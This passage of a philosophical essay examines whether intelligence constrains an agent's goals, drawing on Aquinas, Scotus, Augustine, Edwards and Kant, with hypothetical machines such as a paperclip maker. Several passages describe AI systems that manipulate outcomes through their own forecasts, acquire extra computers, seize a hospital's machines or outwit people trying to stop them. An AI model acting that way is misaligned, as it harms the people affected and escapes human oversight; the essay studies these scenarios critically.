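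The machine must also choose which computations to run, since no real machine can examine every theory. The objection is weaker here, because a rule such as "examine simple theories first" is no more a goal than the deducing program's rule of drawing the shortest conclusion first. The rule would matter more if the machine could acquire extra computers, because they would help it answer almost any question. A fixed limit on computation is meant to remove the incentive to acquire them.

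The objection is strongest for answers that change what they describe. Suppose an oracle publishes a probability p that a bank will fail. Depositors react to the forecast, which makes the true probability of failure 0.1 + 0.8p. The oracle's penalty is the squared error of its forecast, which is (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it survives. Its expected penalty is 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

| Published forecast | True probability of failure | Expected penalty |
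|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The only forecast that matches the true probability, 0.5, has the worst expected penalty. An oracle that took its own influence into account and minimized this penalty would announce that the bank was certain either to survive or to fail, and these two forecasts have the same expected penalty. An oracle with no interest in banks could therefore ruin one by the way it breaks the tie.

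Training on records of past events avoids this incentive, since no forecast can change what has already happened. But the trained system may still take its influence into account once people begin to act on its answers. For oracles that continue to learn in use, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested another remedy in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Occasionally, at random, a device erases the oracle's answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle is scored only when this happens. Its score never depends on what readers do, so it has no reason to influence them.

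The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. If the bank would fail with probability 0.2 without a forecast, the oracle's best answer is 0.2. Publishing that answer would raise the probability to 0.26, so someone who cares about the bank still has to decide whether to publish it.

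## Whether every will aims at something it takes to be good

Scientist AI is a proposal for a mind that understands the world but has no goals in it. Aquinas would have doubted that such a mind is possible. He held that anything with an intellect also has a will, and that a will always tends towards something the intellect understands as good. Philosophers call this view of the will the guise of the good, meaning that an agent sees whatever it wants as good in some respect. Tenenbaum's *The Guise of the Good* traces versions of the view back at least to Plato. If it holds for machines, the sand counter must see something good in counting sand, and we might hope that a more intelligent machine would recognize that counting sand has little value.

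### Aquinas's argument

In *The Will of the Angels*, part of the *Summa Theologica*, Aquinas sorts inclinations by the knowledge behind them. A plant tends towards its good without knowing anything. An animal perceives a particular good, such as a sweet taste, and pursues it. A being with an intellect can also grasp what it is for something to be good, so it is inclined towards good in general, and Aquinas calls this inclination the will. A sheep runs from a wolf by an inborn judgement that wolves are harmful, whereas a shepherd can consider whether running is good.

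Aquinas argues that the will tends only towards good in *The Objects of the Will*, another part of the same work. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An appetite is a thing's inclination towards something.
2. A thing has inclinations only towards what resembles it and suits it.
3. Everything that exists is good in some way, simply because it exists.
4. So every inclination is towards something good.
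5. The will follows understanding, so it tends towards things as the agent understands them.
6. So the will tends towards what the agent understands as good, even if the agent is mistaken.

A modern reader is least likely to accept the third step. It depends on Aquinas's view, set out in *Of Goodness in General*, that goodness and being are the same in reality and differ only in idea. Without this view, the argument shows at most that things tend towards what suits them.

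Aquinas considers the objection that the will should be able to seek both good and bad, since one power can have opposite objects, as sight does with white and black. He replies that the will responds to both, by seeking the good and avoiding the bad. A person can choose to speak or to stay silent, but only because each can seem good.

### What the doctrine allows an agent to want

The last step of the argument gives a formal reading of the guise of the good, on which an agent must see its goal as good but the goal can be anything. In Francesco Orsi's *The Guise of the Good*, a survey with the same title as Tenenbaum's, "good" stands in for more specific ideas such as the pleasant, the beautiful or the lesser evil. The doctrine doesn't settle what anyone ultimately wants, and it allows people to want things that aren't actually good in any way.

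This reading does not affect the orthogonality thesis. A machine that makes paperclips could regard paperclips as its good, and the sand counter could regard an accurate count as its own. Even the machine in the storm example that wants the villagers dead could regard their deaths as good.

The formal reading might exclude more goals if only some things could seem good to anyone. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a person who says that he wants a saucer of mud. We can't make sense of him unless he can tell us what is desirable about having it. If someone pumps water to make it flow a mile south, we still want to know why, but if he does it so that children can drink, Tenenbaum thinks we need no further explanation. The sand counter could say that it values knowledge, which most people would understand. The paperclip maker would have more trouble explaining its goal. But the fact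 that people can't make sense of a goal is weak evidence that no possible mind could have it.

On the substantive reading, every will is drawn to what really is good, so an agent pursues something worthless or harmful only because of a mistake or some disorder. Aquinas supports a version of this in *The Malice of the Angels with Regard to Sin*. He argues that a thing inclined towards one particular good can also naturally tend to do harm, as fire does when it burns things. But good in general has no evil attached to it, so a being whose intellect inclines it towards good in general can't be evil by nature. If he is right, nobody could build a mind naturally inclined to kill villagers, though a mind might still come to choose their deaths.

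Whether the substantive reading limits final goals depends on whose good is meant. Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, defends the doctrine by defining good as the fulfilment of appetites that belong to a thing's nature. In human beings, these include appetites for food, knowledge and friendship. But if the sand counter has a nature, counting seems to be part of it, and then counting really is good for it. Oderberg could reply that he is talking only about living things, but the same problem would arise for an intelligent alien that had evolved a natural appetite for counting.

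Such goals are excluded only if the real good is the same for every intelligent being. Aquinas thinks it is, because he identifies the universal good with God. Someone who doesn't share that belief needs another reason to think that all intelligent beings have the same good.

### The angel's choice

The fall of the angels, in which some angels chose evil, is a difficult case for the substantive reading. Aristotle could explain wrongdoing by ignorance, strong passions or bad habits. Hoffmann points out in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy* that Christian theologians couldn't explain the fall this way, because they believed God had made all the angels good, with excellent minds and no bodily passions. Medieval thinkers used these angels much as philosophers now use thought experiments, to study how the intellect and the will interact when nothing else interferes.

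Aquinas distinguishes two ways of choosing wrongly. The first is to choose something bad in itself, as an adulterer does. He may know that adultery is wrong, but passion or habit makes this particular act seem good to him at the time. The second is to choose something good in the wrong way, like someone who prays but ignores the Church's rules for prayer. An angel could sin in this second way even though it has no passions to mislead it and had no bad habits before its first sin.

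Aquinas thinks the devil fell because he wanted to reach complete happiness, which is a real good, by his own power and not as a gift from God. The devil didn't want to become God's equal, because he knew this was impossible. Aquinas adds that a creature can't want to become a higher kind of thing. In his example, a donkey doesn't want to be a horse, because it would cease to exist if it became one.

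*That in Spirits there may be Sin, and how*, a chapter of Aquinas's *Summa contra Gentiles*, describes the same choice in terms of final ends. Every will wants its own well-being. God's well-being is the final end of everything, so God can't go wrong by willing it. A creature ought to direct its well-being to a higher end, but nothing in its nature guarantees that it will. The fallen angel made its own well-being its final end and fitted its other choices to that end. Aquinas thinks it was probably the highest angel, because only a being with very great perfections would have been content with them.

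This comes close to describing a highly intelligent agent with a bad final goal. A critic could reply that the angel's intelligence must have failed when it chose, since Aquinas says that it didn't consider something it should have considered. Pasnau's *On Fallen Angels* quotes an early work in which Aquinas similarly says that a choice can look right given one fact and wrong given all of them. Perhaps an even more intelligent angel would have considered all the facts.

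But Aquinas says that this kind of sin doesn't presuppose ignorance. The angel had the knowledge it needed and freely failed to attend to it. According to Hoffmann, medieval thinkers who discussed the question broadly agreed that an evil choice can't be traced entirely to the intellect. Most still thought something goes wrong in a sinner's thinking, so they rejected the possibility of "clear-eyed evildoing", Hoffmann's term for doing evil in full awareness that it is evil.

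Aquinas says in *The Punishment of the Demons* that the devil and the other demons kept all their natural knowledge after the fall. They lost some of the knowledge that comes from grace, including all of the kind that produces love for God. He says they never repent because an angel grasps the matter all at once and holds to its choice forever, while people reason from one consideration to another and so can change their minds. On this account, the angel's superior way of understanding makes it less likely than a human being to reconsider a bad goal.

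### Scotus and the power to hold back

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan theologian of the generation after Aquinas, relied less than Aquinas did on a failure of attention to explain the fall. *The Two-Wills Theory in the Franciscan Tradition* (Schumacher, 2024) describes Scotus's view that every act of will comes from one of two affections, or standing inclinations. The affection for advantage seeks the agent's own happiness and fulfilment. The affection for justice restrains that search when it would conflict with God's will.

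Scotus says that these are the same will considered in two ways. If the will were only an appetite that followed the intellect, it would pursue as strongly as possible the best thing the intellect presented. Because it is also free, it can hold back. The expected-utility planner in the storm resembles the will without this freedom, since it always takes the option with the highest score.

Scotus credited his theory of the will to Anselm, who imagined an angel receiving inclinations to happiness and justice one at a time. Schumacher argues that their theories differ significantly and that Scotus's Franciscan predecessors in Paris held an earlier form of his theory.

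Like Aquinas, Scotus thought Lucifer began by loving something good. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 3, "Eudaemonism," Section 3.2.2* explains that Scotus distinguished loving God for God's own sake, loving union with God, and loving the satisfaction this union brings. In Scotus's account, Lucifer started by loving union with God and came to love it too much, as his own advantage.

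The two accounts suggest different remedies for bad choices. If such choices come from failing to consider what matters, as Aquinas thought, an agent that reliably considered everything relevant would choose well. If Scotus is right, such an agent might see exactly what justice required and still not restrain itself. More intelligence would then help only if the agent already cared enough about justice.

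### Whether Christianity rejects the orthogonality thesis

Micah Redding, executive director of the Christian Transhumanist Association, argued in a talk that Catholic and Orthodox Christianity reject the orthogonality thesis. In *Playing God*, he says that "Intelligence itself is alignment". He points to the doctrine that the three persons of the Trinity always act together, and to Dante's *Divine Comedy*, where all beings converge as they rise towards God. He also quotes the theologian David Bentley Hart, who writes that the better a rational will knows the good, the more it will long for it.

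The best case for Redding's claim begins with the doctrine that evil is a privation, the absence of a good that ought to be present, as blindness is the absence of sight. If evil is only a lack, it has nothing of its own to attract a mind away from the good. Aquinas also holds that goodness and truth coincide in reality, so a mind that learns more truth also learns more about what is good. Since the will tends towards what the intellect sees as good, greater understanding should bring it closer to God, the complete good, unless something interferes. On this view, the sand counter is so absorbed in a small good that it hasn't noticed the larger ones.

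However, the view that evil is a privation of good doesn't rule out the sand counter. An accurate count is a real good, if a minor one, and the machine's fault would be to put it above people's lives. Aquinas finds the same kind of disorder in the fallen angel. A mind can know everything about engineering while its will lacks justice, just as a blind man can have perfect hearing.

Aquinas also denies that intellect and will are the same power in any creature. The intellect brings things into the mind by knowing them, while the will inclines towards the things themselves. God is the only being whose intellect and will are both identical with his nature. Redding's slogan therefore fits Aquinas's account of God much better than his account of angels.

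Redding recognises that Satan is a problem for his view. He answers that Satan isn't a superintelligence but something more like an animal, a virus or a parasite. He cites Dante's Satan, a monster trapped in ice, gnawing on bodies. He also cites the biblical scholar N. T. Wright, who calls Satan a sub-personal force, and the Catholic thinker René Girard, who says Satan has no real being of his own.

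Redding sees this as a near consensus among people who have thought about the problem, but it conflicts with Aquinas's view that the devil was probably the highest angel and kept his natural knowledge after he fell. Dante's monstrous Satan doesn't help much either, because Dante shows him long after his rebellion and so doesn't explain how a brilliant angel came to rebel.

Redding could reply that the demons lack the most important kind of knowledge, the kind that produces love for God. If we count that knowledge as part of intelligence, no demon is fully intelligent. But Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence in a narrow sense, and the demons still have that. Aquinas also says that the knowledge they lack comes from grace, so a creature couldn't acquire it just by becoming better at reasoning.

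The fallen angel is therefore strong evidence that Aquinas would reject claim D, that intelligence settles whether an agent's inclination is good or bad, because good and bad angels have the same kind of mind. It is weaker evidence that he would accept the orthogonality thesis, which allows far stranger goals than the devil's. Aquinas thought that every agent with a will wants its own well-being and can't want the opposite. On this view, a sand counter could not gladly destroy itself to finish the count unless its well-being consisted in the count. Redding is right that this tradition limits what a mind can want, but a highly intelligent agent can still have a bad will within those limits.

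### Wanting something because it is bad

Many modern philosophers reject even the formal reading. A favourite example comes from Augustine's *Confessions*, where he recalls stealing pears with some friends as a boy. They ended up feeding the pears to pigs. *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft* discusses his search for what had attracted him to the theft. He could find nothing except its wrongness.

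In 1979, Michael Stocker attacked what he saw as the prevailing view that the good, and only the good, attracts us. One of his examples was depression, since a depressed woman may see that it would be good to visit her friends and still not want to. This shows that the good doesn't always attract us, but the guise of the good is only the thesis that whatever does attract us seems good.

Spite is a more direct challenge. *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* (Kirwin, 2023) describes a person who makes a cutting remark because it will hurt, and who admits that this makes the remark thoroughly bad. Defenders usually look for something else that attracts such a person, such as a feeling of power. Anscombe suggested that Satan, who says in Milton's *Paradise Lost* that evil shall be his good, values his liberty and sees goodness as slavish. Tenenbaum adds that Satan doesn't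 seem to enjoy badly played music or disgusting food, so badness as such can't be what attracts him.

*Is Satan a lover of the good?* (2000) objects that such replies turn Satan into a secret admirer of goodness. It proposes instead that perverse agents are simply "lovers of success in action". That would explain why Satan prefers a successful temptation to a failed one, but not why he wants to tempt people at all.

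This dispute is hard to settle with examples because a defender can nearly always find some good that the agent might have seen. Oderberg expects arguments over counterexamples to end in stalemate. But defenders risk making their claim empty. Thomas Hobbes held that people call things good because they want them. If seeing something as good is no more than wanting it, the guise of the good is true but uninformative about desire. In a related criticism, Bernard Williams thought it takes an "extra step" to get from wanting something to thinking of it as good, as Orsi explains in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*.

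Weakness of will raises a similar problem. A student watches a whole television series when she believes she should be studying for an exam. One reply is that she must see some good in the series, even if she thinks studying is better. But people also have desires they see no good in. The philosopher Gary Watson imagined a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket.

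Tenenbaum compares such desires to optical illusions. Two lines can still look unequal after we have measured them and found them equal. Similarly, hitting the opponent can look good to the squash player even though he believes there is nothing good about it. This comparison requires what Tenenbaum calls the attitude version of the doctrine, on which wanting something is itself a way of taking it to be good. On the content version, the agent must believe that the thing is good, which makes it harder to explain the squash player, as well as small children and animals, who want things without seeming to have beliefs about value.

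### Velleman and Setiya on what action requires

In another paper called *The Guise of the Good* (1992), David Velleman complained that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he finds it desirable. Velleman thought the capacity to act is too general to require such an outlook, and suggested that action aims instead at making sense of oneself. Tenenbaum asks why, in that case, a person shouldn't give up a little self-understanding for a lot of money. A defender of the guise of the good can more easily answer the same question about the good, because money would attract the person only as another good.

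Kieran Setiya objects that even if people must know why they are acting in order to act intentionally, they need to know only the reason that explains the action, which may not justify it. A man who knows that he is lighting a cigarette because he craves one seems to know everything he needs to know to act intentionally, even if he thinks the craving is no reason at all to smoke.

Tenenbaum replies with a puzzle from G. E. Moore. Other people can say that it is raining and I don't believe it, but I can't sensibly say this myself. Similarly, an observer can explain my action by a reason she considers worthless, but it doesn't follow that I can act on a reason I consider worthless. This reply is persuasive if deciding what to do is enough like deciding what to believe. Setiya's smoker is a reason to doubt that the two are enough alike, unless the cigarette still looks good to him in the way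 that the lines still look unequal.

If the critics are right, agents can have goals the doctrine rules out, such as doing evil for its own sake. Holmen (2015) argues in *Action and the problem of evil* that nothing in the nature of human agency excludes this. If the defenders are right, an agent can still have any goal it could take to be good. Neither view undermines the orthogonality thesis, but it remains unclear whether the doctrine applies to machines at all.

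### Machines that optimise without evaluating

The planner in the storm example gives a utility of 1 to outcomes in which the sand records survive, but this number need not express a judgment that those outcomes are good. Its engineers could instead use a number labeled "cost", assign 0 to those outcomes and 1 to all others, and have the machine minimize expected cost. Moving the records would have an expected cost of 0.05, compared with 0.40 for the sea wall and 0.80 for evacuating the village, so the machine would move the records under either label.

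Under the content version of the doctrine, neither machine takes anything to be good unless it also has some belief about value. A supporter of the attitude version could say that both machines take the records' survival to be good just by pursuing it. But then "taking it to be good" seems to mean no more than "pursuing it", which again makes the doctrine empty.

Some theories of desire avoid the problem because they don't mention value. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) contrasts the view that desires are positive evaluations with the view that they are states that motivate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version of the second view, in which a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions. On that account, the sand counter can want an accurate count even if it has no idea of goodness.

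A defender of the guise of the good could answer that such a machine doesn't act. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, although he has no interest in hearing anything on them. Quinn thought that this urge gave the man no reason to turn them on, and Tenenbaum suggests that the man may not be acting intentionally. The sand counter might be like him. But this answer saves the doctrine only by excluding a machine that can plan for years and outwit everyone who tries to stop it, so the doctrine can't limit that machine's goals.

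The sand counter is more like the fox in Aquinas's discussion of the demons than like an arrow. The fox hunts with skill and deceit because it is naturally inclined towards its food, and Aquinas says that slyness isn't evil in a fox. He might have compared the sand counter to an arrow, which flies to a target the archer has chosen, but the sand counter can also find another way round a wall. He would probably have denied that a machine with no grasp of good in general had an intellect, however well it planned.

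A machine that can talk about goodness is harder to classify. Suppose the sand counter can explain as well as any philosopher why the villagers' lives are worth more than its records. It has the concept of goodness, but it might use that concept only to predict what the villagers will do, and still choose its actions by the count alone.

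## Whether an agent's disposition must be morally good or bad

Many people would call the sand counter evil if it understood why the villagers mattered and still let them drown to save its records. If it didn't know that they mattered, people might call it dangerous but not evil. Claim C, that an agent's inclination must be morally good or bad, seems to rule out that second judgment.

A machine that makes paperclips is a useful test of the claim because it can do great harm without wanting to. Suppose its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it has to get rid of some acid. It can pour the acid into a river, which will poison forty people downstream, or store it in tanks, which will harm nobody. The machine knows about the people, but the harm to them doesn't affect its choice. It uses whichever method yields more paperclips and chooses at random if they tie.

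We can compare the paperclip maker with three other machines. A reluctant machine also puts paperclips first, but it avoids harming people when it can do so without making fewer paperclips. A cruel machine's main goal is to poison people. A scrupulous machine never poisons anyone, no matter how many paperclips it must give up. The table shows the average number of people each machine would poison.

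| Machine | The methods tie | The river yields one extra paperclip | The tanks yield one extra paperclip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maker | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Reluctant machine | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Cruel machine | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Scrupulous machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers measure how dangerous the machines are in three situations. Whether any of them is evil depends on what makes a disposition evil, a question Christian writers were already debating in the fifth century.

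### Augustine and Pelagius on the neutral will

Pelagius, a Christian teacher from Britain, thought that everyone starts out morally neutral. He wrote that we are born with a capacity for good and bad conduct but "as without virtue, so also without vice" (reproduced by BKV, an online library of early Christian writings). He thought that we deserve praise or blame only for what we do. In a letter to a young woman named Demetrias (excerpted on the website The Gospel Truth), he adds that persevering in goodness would not be a virtue if we had no power to turn to evil. By the same reasoning, the paperclip maker has no vice if it has no power to pursue anything but paperclips.

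Augustine, in *Of the Merits and Remission of Sins*, argues that a will must be either good or bad, because we either love righteousness or we don't. The more we love it, the better our will is, and a will that doesn't love it at all is "wholly depraved". He was trying to show that a good will is a gift from God. If God gave people only a will that could become good or bad, and they made it good by themselves, their contribution would be better than God's, which Augustine thought absurd.

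The paperclip maker doesn't love righteousness at all, but this argument condemns it only if it ought to love righteousness. A mousetrap doesn't love righteousness either, and nobody thinks a mousetrap is depraved. Augustine could assume that obligation because he was writing about human beings. Anselm did not assume it about his unfinished angel and held that, since the angel had never received justice, it was not unjust.

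Pelagius compared our capacity to act with a root that can produce flowers or thorns, as the planter chooses. In *On the Grace of Christ*, Augustine objects that good and bad actions grow from different roots, love and cupidity (disordered desire). Pelagius also said that God gives us sight but that we decide whether to use it well. Augustine replies that a person may look at a beggar with compassion or at a woman with lust, and that both feelings come from within.

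In *The Free Will of Man is an Intermediate Power*, a chapter of *On the Spirit and the Letter* (CCEL), Augustine describes free will as a neutral power that can turn towards faith or unbelief. But he thinks that what people love makes their will good or bad. The paperclip maker's skill at planning is neutral in the same way, since it could equally well serve a machine that cared about people.

Pelagius rejected claim C, at least for newborn babies, but he could still accept claim B, that an agent must have some inclination. A newborn baby wants milk, and Pelagius could say that this desire is neither a virtue nor a vice. The regress that arises for Anselm's blank angel therefore doesn't refute him. To refute him, Augustine would need to show that even a baby's first desires are morally good or bad.

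### Edwards on indifference as a vice

Edwards argued that some kinds of indifference are vices. In Part III of *Freedom of the Will*, he considers the view that an act can be virtuous only if the will was indifferent beforehand. If this were true, he says, the most cold-hearted people would perform the best acts, because they would be the most free. Most people instead think better of a man who visits a sick friend out of deep affection than of one who might just as easily have stayed at home. Edwards adds that if someone proposed that he kill his father, it would be vile to be undecided even for a moment.

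Edwards also points out that a mind equally inclined to commit a crime or not is as likely to commit it as not. The paperclip maker is in this position when the two methods tie, so it poisons twenty people on average. We could score each machine's concern for other people, with positive numbers for kindness, negative numbers for cruelty, and zero for the paperclip maker. Edwards's example shows that zero is not morally neutral for someone who ought to care. A son who tossed a coin to decide whether to kill his father would have a terrible character, even if he felt no hatred.

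But Edwards didn't think that everything harmful was vicious. Earlier in the book, he says that a fire that burns down a city is not a moral agent. He says the same of animals, because they have no sense of right and wrong and moral considerations can't influence them. The paperclip maker reasons far better than any animal, but if moral considerations can't influence it, it lacks an important part of what Edwards requires of a moral agent. He could then call it harmful, like the fire, without calling it wicked.

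### Taylor's objection to built-in virtue

Suppose engineers build a machine that cares about people from the moment they switch it on. John Taylor, an English minister, would have denied that its kindness was a virtue. In *The Scripture-Doctrine of Original Sin* (1740), he argued that God could not have created Adam righteous, because Adam had to choose to be righteous, and he had to exist and think before he could choose. By the same reasoning, a disposition that an agent never chose presumably can't be a vice either, so the paperclip maker's disposition wouldn't be one.

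Edwards replied in his book on original sin, published in 1758. He argued that a choice is virtuous only if it comes from a good disposition. If Adam had chosen righteousness without loving it, perhaps because he expected a reward, his choice would not have been virtuous. A good disposition must therefore come before the first good choice, so it can't be the result of one. Edwards concluded that God must have created Adam with dispositions that were already right or wrong, because he thought there was no middle between right and wrong, just as there is none between straight and crooked.

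The comparison with straight and crooked works for lines, but a smell is neither, and a taste for tea likewise seems neither right nor wrong. Edwards's claim is more plausible if it is about a moral agent's dispositions as a whole. Someone who likes tea and cares about nobody is not morally neutral, because moral agents ought to care about other people.

Edwards and Taylor also disagreed about whether the origin of a disposition matters. Edwards held that a disposition is virtuous or vicious because of what it is, not because of what caused it. Otherwise its cause would have to be virtuous or vicious too, and so on without end. This is a plausible account of how we judge character, since we admire a naturally generous woman without asking whether she made herself generous. Taylor's objection is more persuasive when we ask how much credit she deserves, since another woman may have worked for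 years to overcome her natural meanness.

If Edwards is right, the fact that engineers gave the paperclip maker its goal does not excuse it. It may still be excused because it can't respond to moral reasons at all.

### Kant's argument against a middle

Kant gave a more elaborate argument against neutrality in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793). He admits that experience seems to show people who are neither good nor bad, or partly both, but he thinks ethics should avoid any moral middle ground for as long as possible. He calls people who share this view "rigorists" and takes the name as praise. For him, a person's character depends on maxims, the general rules on which the person acts, and we can't observe these directly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

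1. The moral law gives every human being a motive to obey it.
2. A motive can lead a free agent to act only if the agent adopts it into a maxim.
3. If the moral law doesn't determine what someone does in a case it applies to, a contrary motive must have done so.
4. So the person has adopted a maxim that allows departures from the law, and is therefore evil.
5. Someone who makes the law their maxim is good.
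6. So nobody's disposition towards the law is neutral.

In a footnote, Kant puts the third step in terms of positive and negative quantities. If pleasure is *a* and pain is −*a*, there is a real middle state, 0, in which someone feels neither. If the moral law did not motivate us, a lack of goodness could also be a simple 0. But it does motivate us, with a force we can call *a*. For the result to be 0, something must push the other way:

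a + x = 0, so x = −a

Kant thinks that when human beings fail to follow the moral law, they must have a motive that opposes it. In his view, they are like a boat with its engine running, which stays still only if something holds it back, and not like a boat with no engine, which stays still because nothing moves it. Jonathan Bennett leaves Kant's calculation out of his plain-English version, *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*, and calls its details obscure.

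The third step is the easiest to doubt. A man who forgets that he promised to meet a friend has failed to do his duty, but he may have had no motive for staying away. He was motivated to do his duty but didn't remember what it required. Kant's argument is stronger when people know what they ought to do and don't do it. He defines an evil person in similar terms, as someone who is conscious of the moral law but has adopted a maxim that allows occasional departures from it.

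#### The order of motives

According to Kant, everyone wants to be happy and feels the pull of the moral law, but good and evil people differ in which motive they put first. An evil person obeys the law only if it doesn't get in the way of happiness, while a good person seeks happiness only within the limits of the law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* entry describes the evil disposition as putting self-conceit above the moral law.

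Good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a good disposition. Kant's example is someone who tells the truth to avoid the worry of keeping lies consistent. Even kindness is not enough, because sympathy agrees with the moral law only by accident and could also lead a person to break it, as when a judge unfairly lets a thief go out of pity. On this view, we can't call the scrupulous machine good until we know why it poisons nobody.

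If the reluctant machine's wish to spare people comes from the moral law, the machine has Kant's evil order of motives, because it follows that wish only when doing so doesn't reduce the number of paperclips it makes. The paperclip maker has no such wish, so it may not count as evil. Kant's standard doesn't measure danger, since the paperclip maker poisons twenty people on average when the methods yield equally many paperclips, while the reluctant machine poisons none.

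The most extreme evil Kant considers is that of a "devilish" being, which takes opposition to the moral law as its motive. He denies that human beings are like this. Even the cruel machine is not evil in this sense, because it would want people to suffer just as much if causing suffering were a duty.

### The brilliant reasoner without a moral law

In another footnote, Kant describes a being much like the paperclip maker. He writes that the most rational mortal being in the world might still need objects of desire to motivate it. It might reason superbly about how to satisfy the greatest total of its desires and never suspect that an absolute moral law could exist. He adds that if this law were not given to us from within, no amount of clever argument would produce it or persuade our will to follow it.

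Kant explains in the footnote why he separates two human predispositions. Through "humanity", we use reason to compare our happiness with other people's, so reason serves other motives. "Personality" is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient motive in itself. The paperclip maker uses reason to serve another motive but apparently has no such respect.

If so, the paperclip maker escapes the argument against a middle, because the first step of that argument is false of a being that the moral law doesn't motivate. Its failure to follow the law would be a simple absence, like the stillness of a boat without an engine. Kant also calls an action that results merely from natural laws morally indifferent, meaning that no command, prohibition or permission applies to it. The deaths of forty people would still be terrible, as they would be in a flood.

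A defender of claim C could answer that the being in the footnote isn't possible. Kant held in his earlier ethical writings that the moral law applies to every rational being, and in *Religion* he says that a free being exempt from the moral law is a contradiction. But the paperclip maker could still fall outside the dichotomy, because it may not be free in Kant's sense, however well it plans. He says that we know we are free and accountable only through the moral law.

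Kant's claim that no moral agent is neutral therefore holds, but only because a being without the moral motive doesn't count as a moral agent. C fails as a claim about every agent that can pursue a goal if the being in the footnote is possible. Kant says only that, as far as we can see, having reason doesn't imply that reason can move the will by itself, which doesn't prove that a being could have reason that lacks this power.

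Unlike the being in the footnote, a modern paperclip maker that had read Kant would know that people believe in a moral law. But Kant's argument depends on whether the law motivates an agent, not on whether the agent has heard of it. A moral internalist thinks that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has some motive not to do it, and so would say that the machine can recite moral rules but doesn't sincerely make moral judgements.

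### Mixed characters and harmless goals

Many people seem to have mixed characters. A man may be devoted to his children and cheat his customers. Kant thinks he can't be good in one way and evil in another, because to be good at all is to adopt the moral law, which is a single law that applies everywhere. If he were partly good, he would have adopted the law both universally and only in part, which is a contradiction.

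This argument succeeds because he sets such a high standard for goodness. If a machine counts each poisoning as a loss of 1,000 paperclips, it will use the tanks unless poisoning forty people by using the river yields more than 40,000 extra paperclips. If a second machine counts each poisoning as a loss of a billion, the river must yield more than 40 billion extra. The second machine is much safer, but both would poison people for enough paperclips. If the moral law is what makes them hesitate, both are evil by Kant's standard, because neither puts the law first unconditionally.

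Kant distinguishes three kinds of evil in people. A frail person adopts good principles but is too weak to follow them, and an impure person needs other motives to do their duty. A wicked person, the worst of the three, puts other motives above the moral law. Kant also allows that when we judge people by their conduct, as a human court does, we can describe them as neutral before any education, or as partly good and partly bad. But he insists that this judgement must give way to the judgement of pure reason, which he compares to a divine tribunal.

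Augustine accepts degrees of goodness more readily, since he thinks a will that loves righteousness less is less good, not evil. Engineers also need to distinguish degrees, because a machine that always tells the truth but would poison a river for enough paperclips requires different precautions from one that lies about everything. Training a language model on one narrow fault can make it behave badly in many other ways, but no argument about the unity of the moral law could have established this fact about how such models learn.

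A machine whose goal has no moral content poses a different challenge to claim C. Suppose one machine's goal is to calculate the first thousand digits of pi on the computer it already has and then stop, while another's is to calculate as many digits as possible. Both goals are only about arithmetic, but the second machine might take over a hospital's computers to calculate more digits. An agent's moral tendency therefore depends on both its goal and what it would do to people to achieve it.

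The first machine seems as close to neutral as an agent could be. A defender of claim C might object that it would ignore a child drowning beside it, but a pocket calculator would too, and we don't consider the calculator morally bad. Ignoring the child would be a moral failing only if the machine had a duty to help. A moral agent does have such duties, and its disposition either respects them or doesn't. Claim C is therefore most plausible as a claim about moral agents, but for them it is close to true by definition.

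### Dangerous, wicked or both

The paperclip maker clearly has a morally bad disposition, since it would poison forty people to make one more paperclip. We can call that disposition a culpable vice only if we also think the paperclip maker deserves blame.

Christian accounts of sin usually involve blame. Haratine's *Sin* describes the common distinction between moral evil, such as murder, and natural evil, such as hurricane damage. The theologian Jesse Couenhoven defines sin as "culpable evil" and holds that only persons sin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Sin in Christian Thought* (2021) lists the medieval philosopher William of Ockham among those who thought that someone can have a vice without being sinful.

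Richard Swinburne distinguishes between objective and subjective sin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone sins objectively by doing something wrong, even without realizing it, and subjectively by doing something they believe is wrong. If the paperclip maker has no moral beliefs, it can't sin subjectively. It could sin objectively only if moral standards applied to its conduct. We may hold a man to standards he doesn't know because he could learn them and care about them. Holding a machine to those standards is much harder to justify if it could learn them but never care about them.

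One might also excuse the machine because it didn't choose its goal. Haratine notes a similar difficulty about original sin. If people are born with a corruption that will inevitably lead them to do wrong, it is hard to see how they are responsible for it. But not everyone thinks responsibility requires choice. The philosopher Robert Adams argues that we can be to blame for feelings we never chose, such as ungrateful anger. Couenhoven holds that people are deeply responsible for what comes from their character. If they are right, a machine that was a person could be to blame for a character its engineers gave it.

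Lack of choice is therefore a weaker excuse than the inability to respond to moral reasons. If the paperclip maker can respond to them and still poisons people for one more paperclip, we have as much reason to call it evil as we would a human factory owner who did the same. A machine that can't respond to them is best described as dangerous but not evil, though its access to the acid must be restricted just as strictly.

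### Theological accounts of artificial agents

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a definition of moral agency that doesn't depend on blame. They defined a moral agent as anything capable of action that can cause moral good or evil. It must interact with its surroundings, change its state independently and learn new ways of operating. The paperclip maker would qualify, and its poisonings would be, in their terms, artificial evil.

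Xu (2023), in *A Theological Account of Artificial Moral Agency*, objects that Floridi and Sanders leave out too much of moral life. Xu prefers the philosopher Deborah Johnson's view that computers are part of the moral world without being moral agents by themselves. In an example by Johnson and Keith Miller, a person and an automatic lock both open a door for someone carrying a heavy package. The result is the same, but only the person acts voluntarily. Johnson thinks computers have purposes, given to them by their designers, but no free intention to act.

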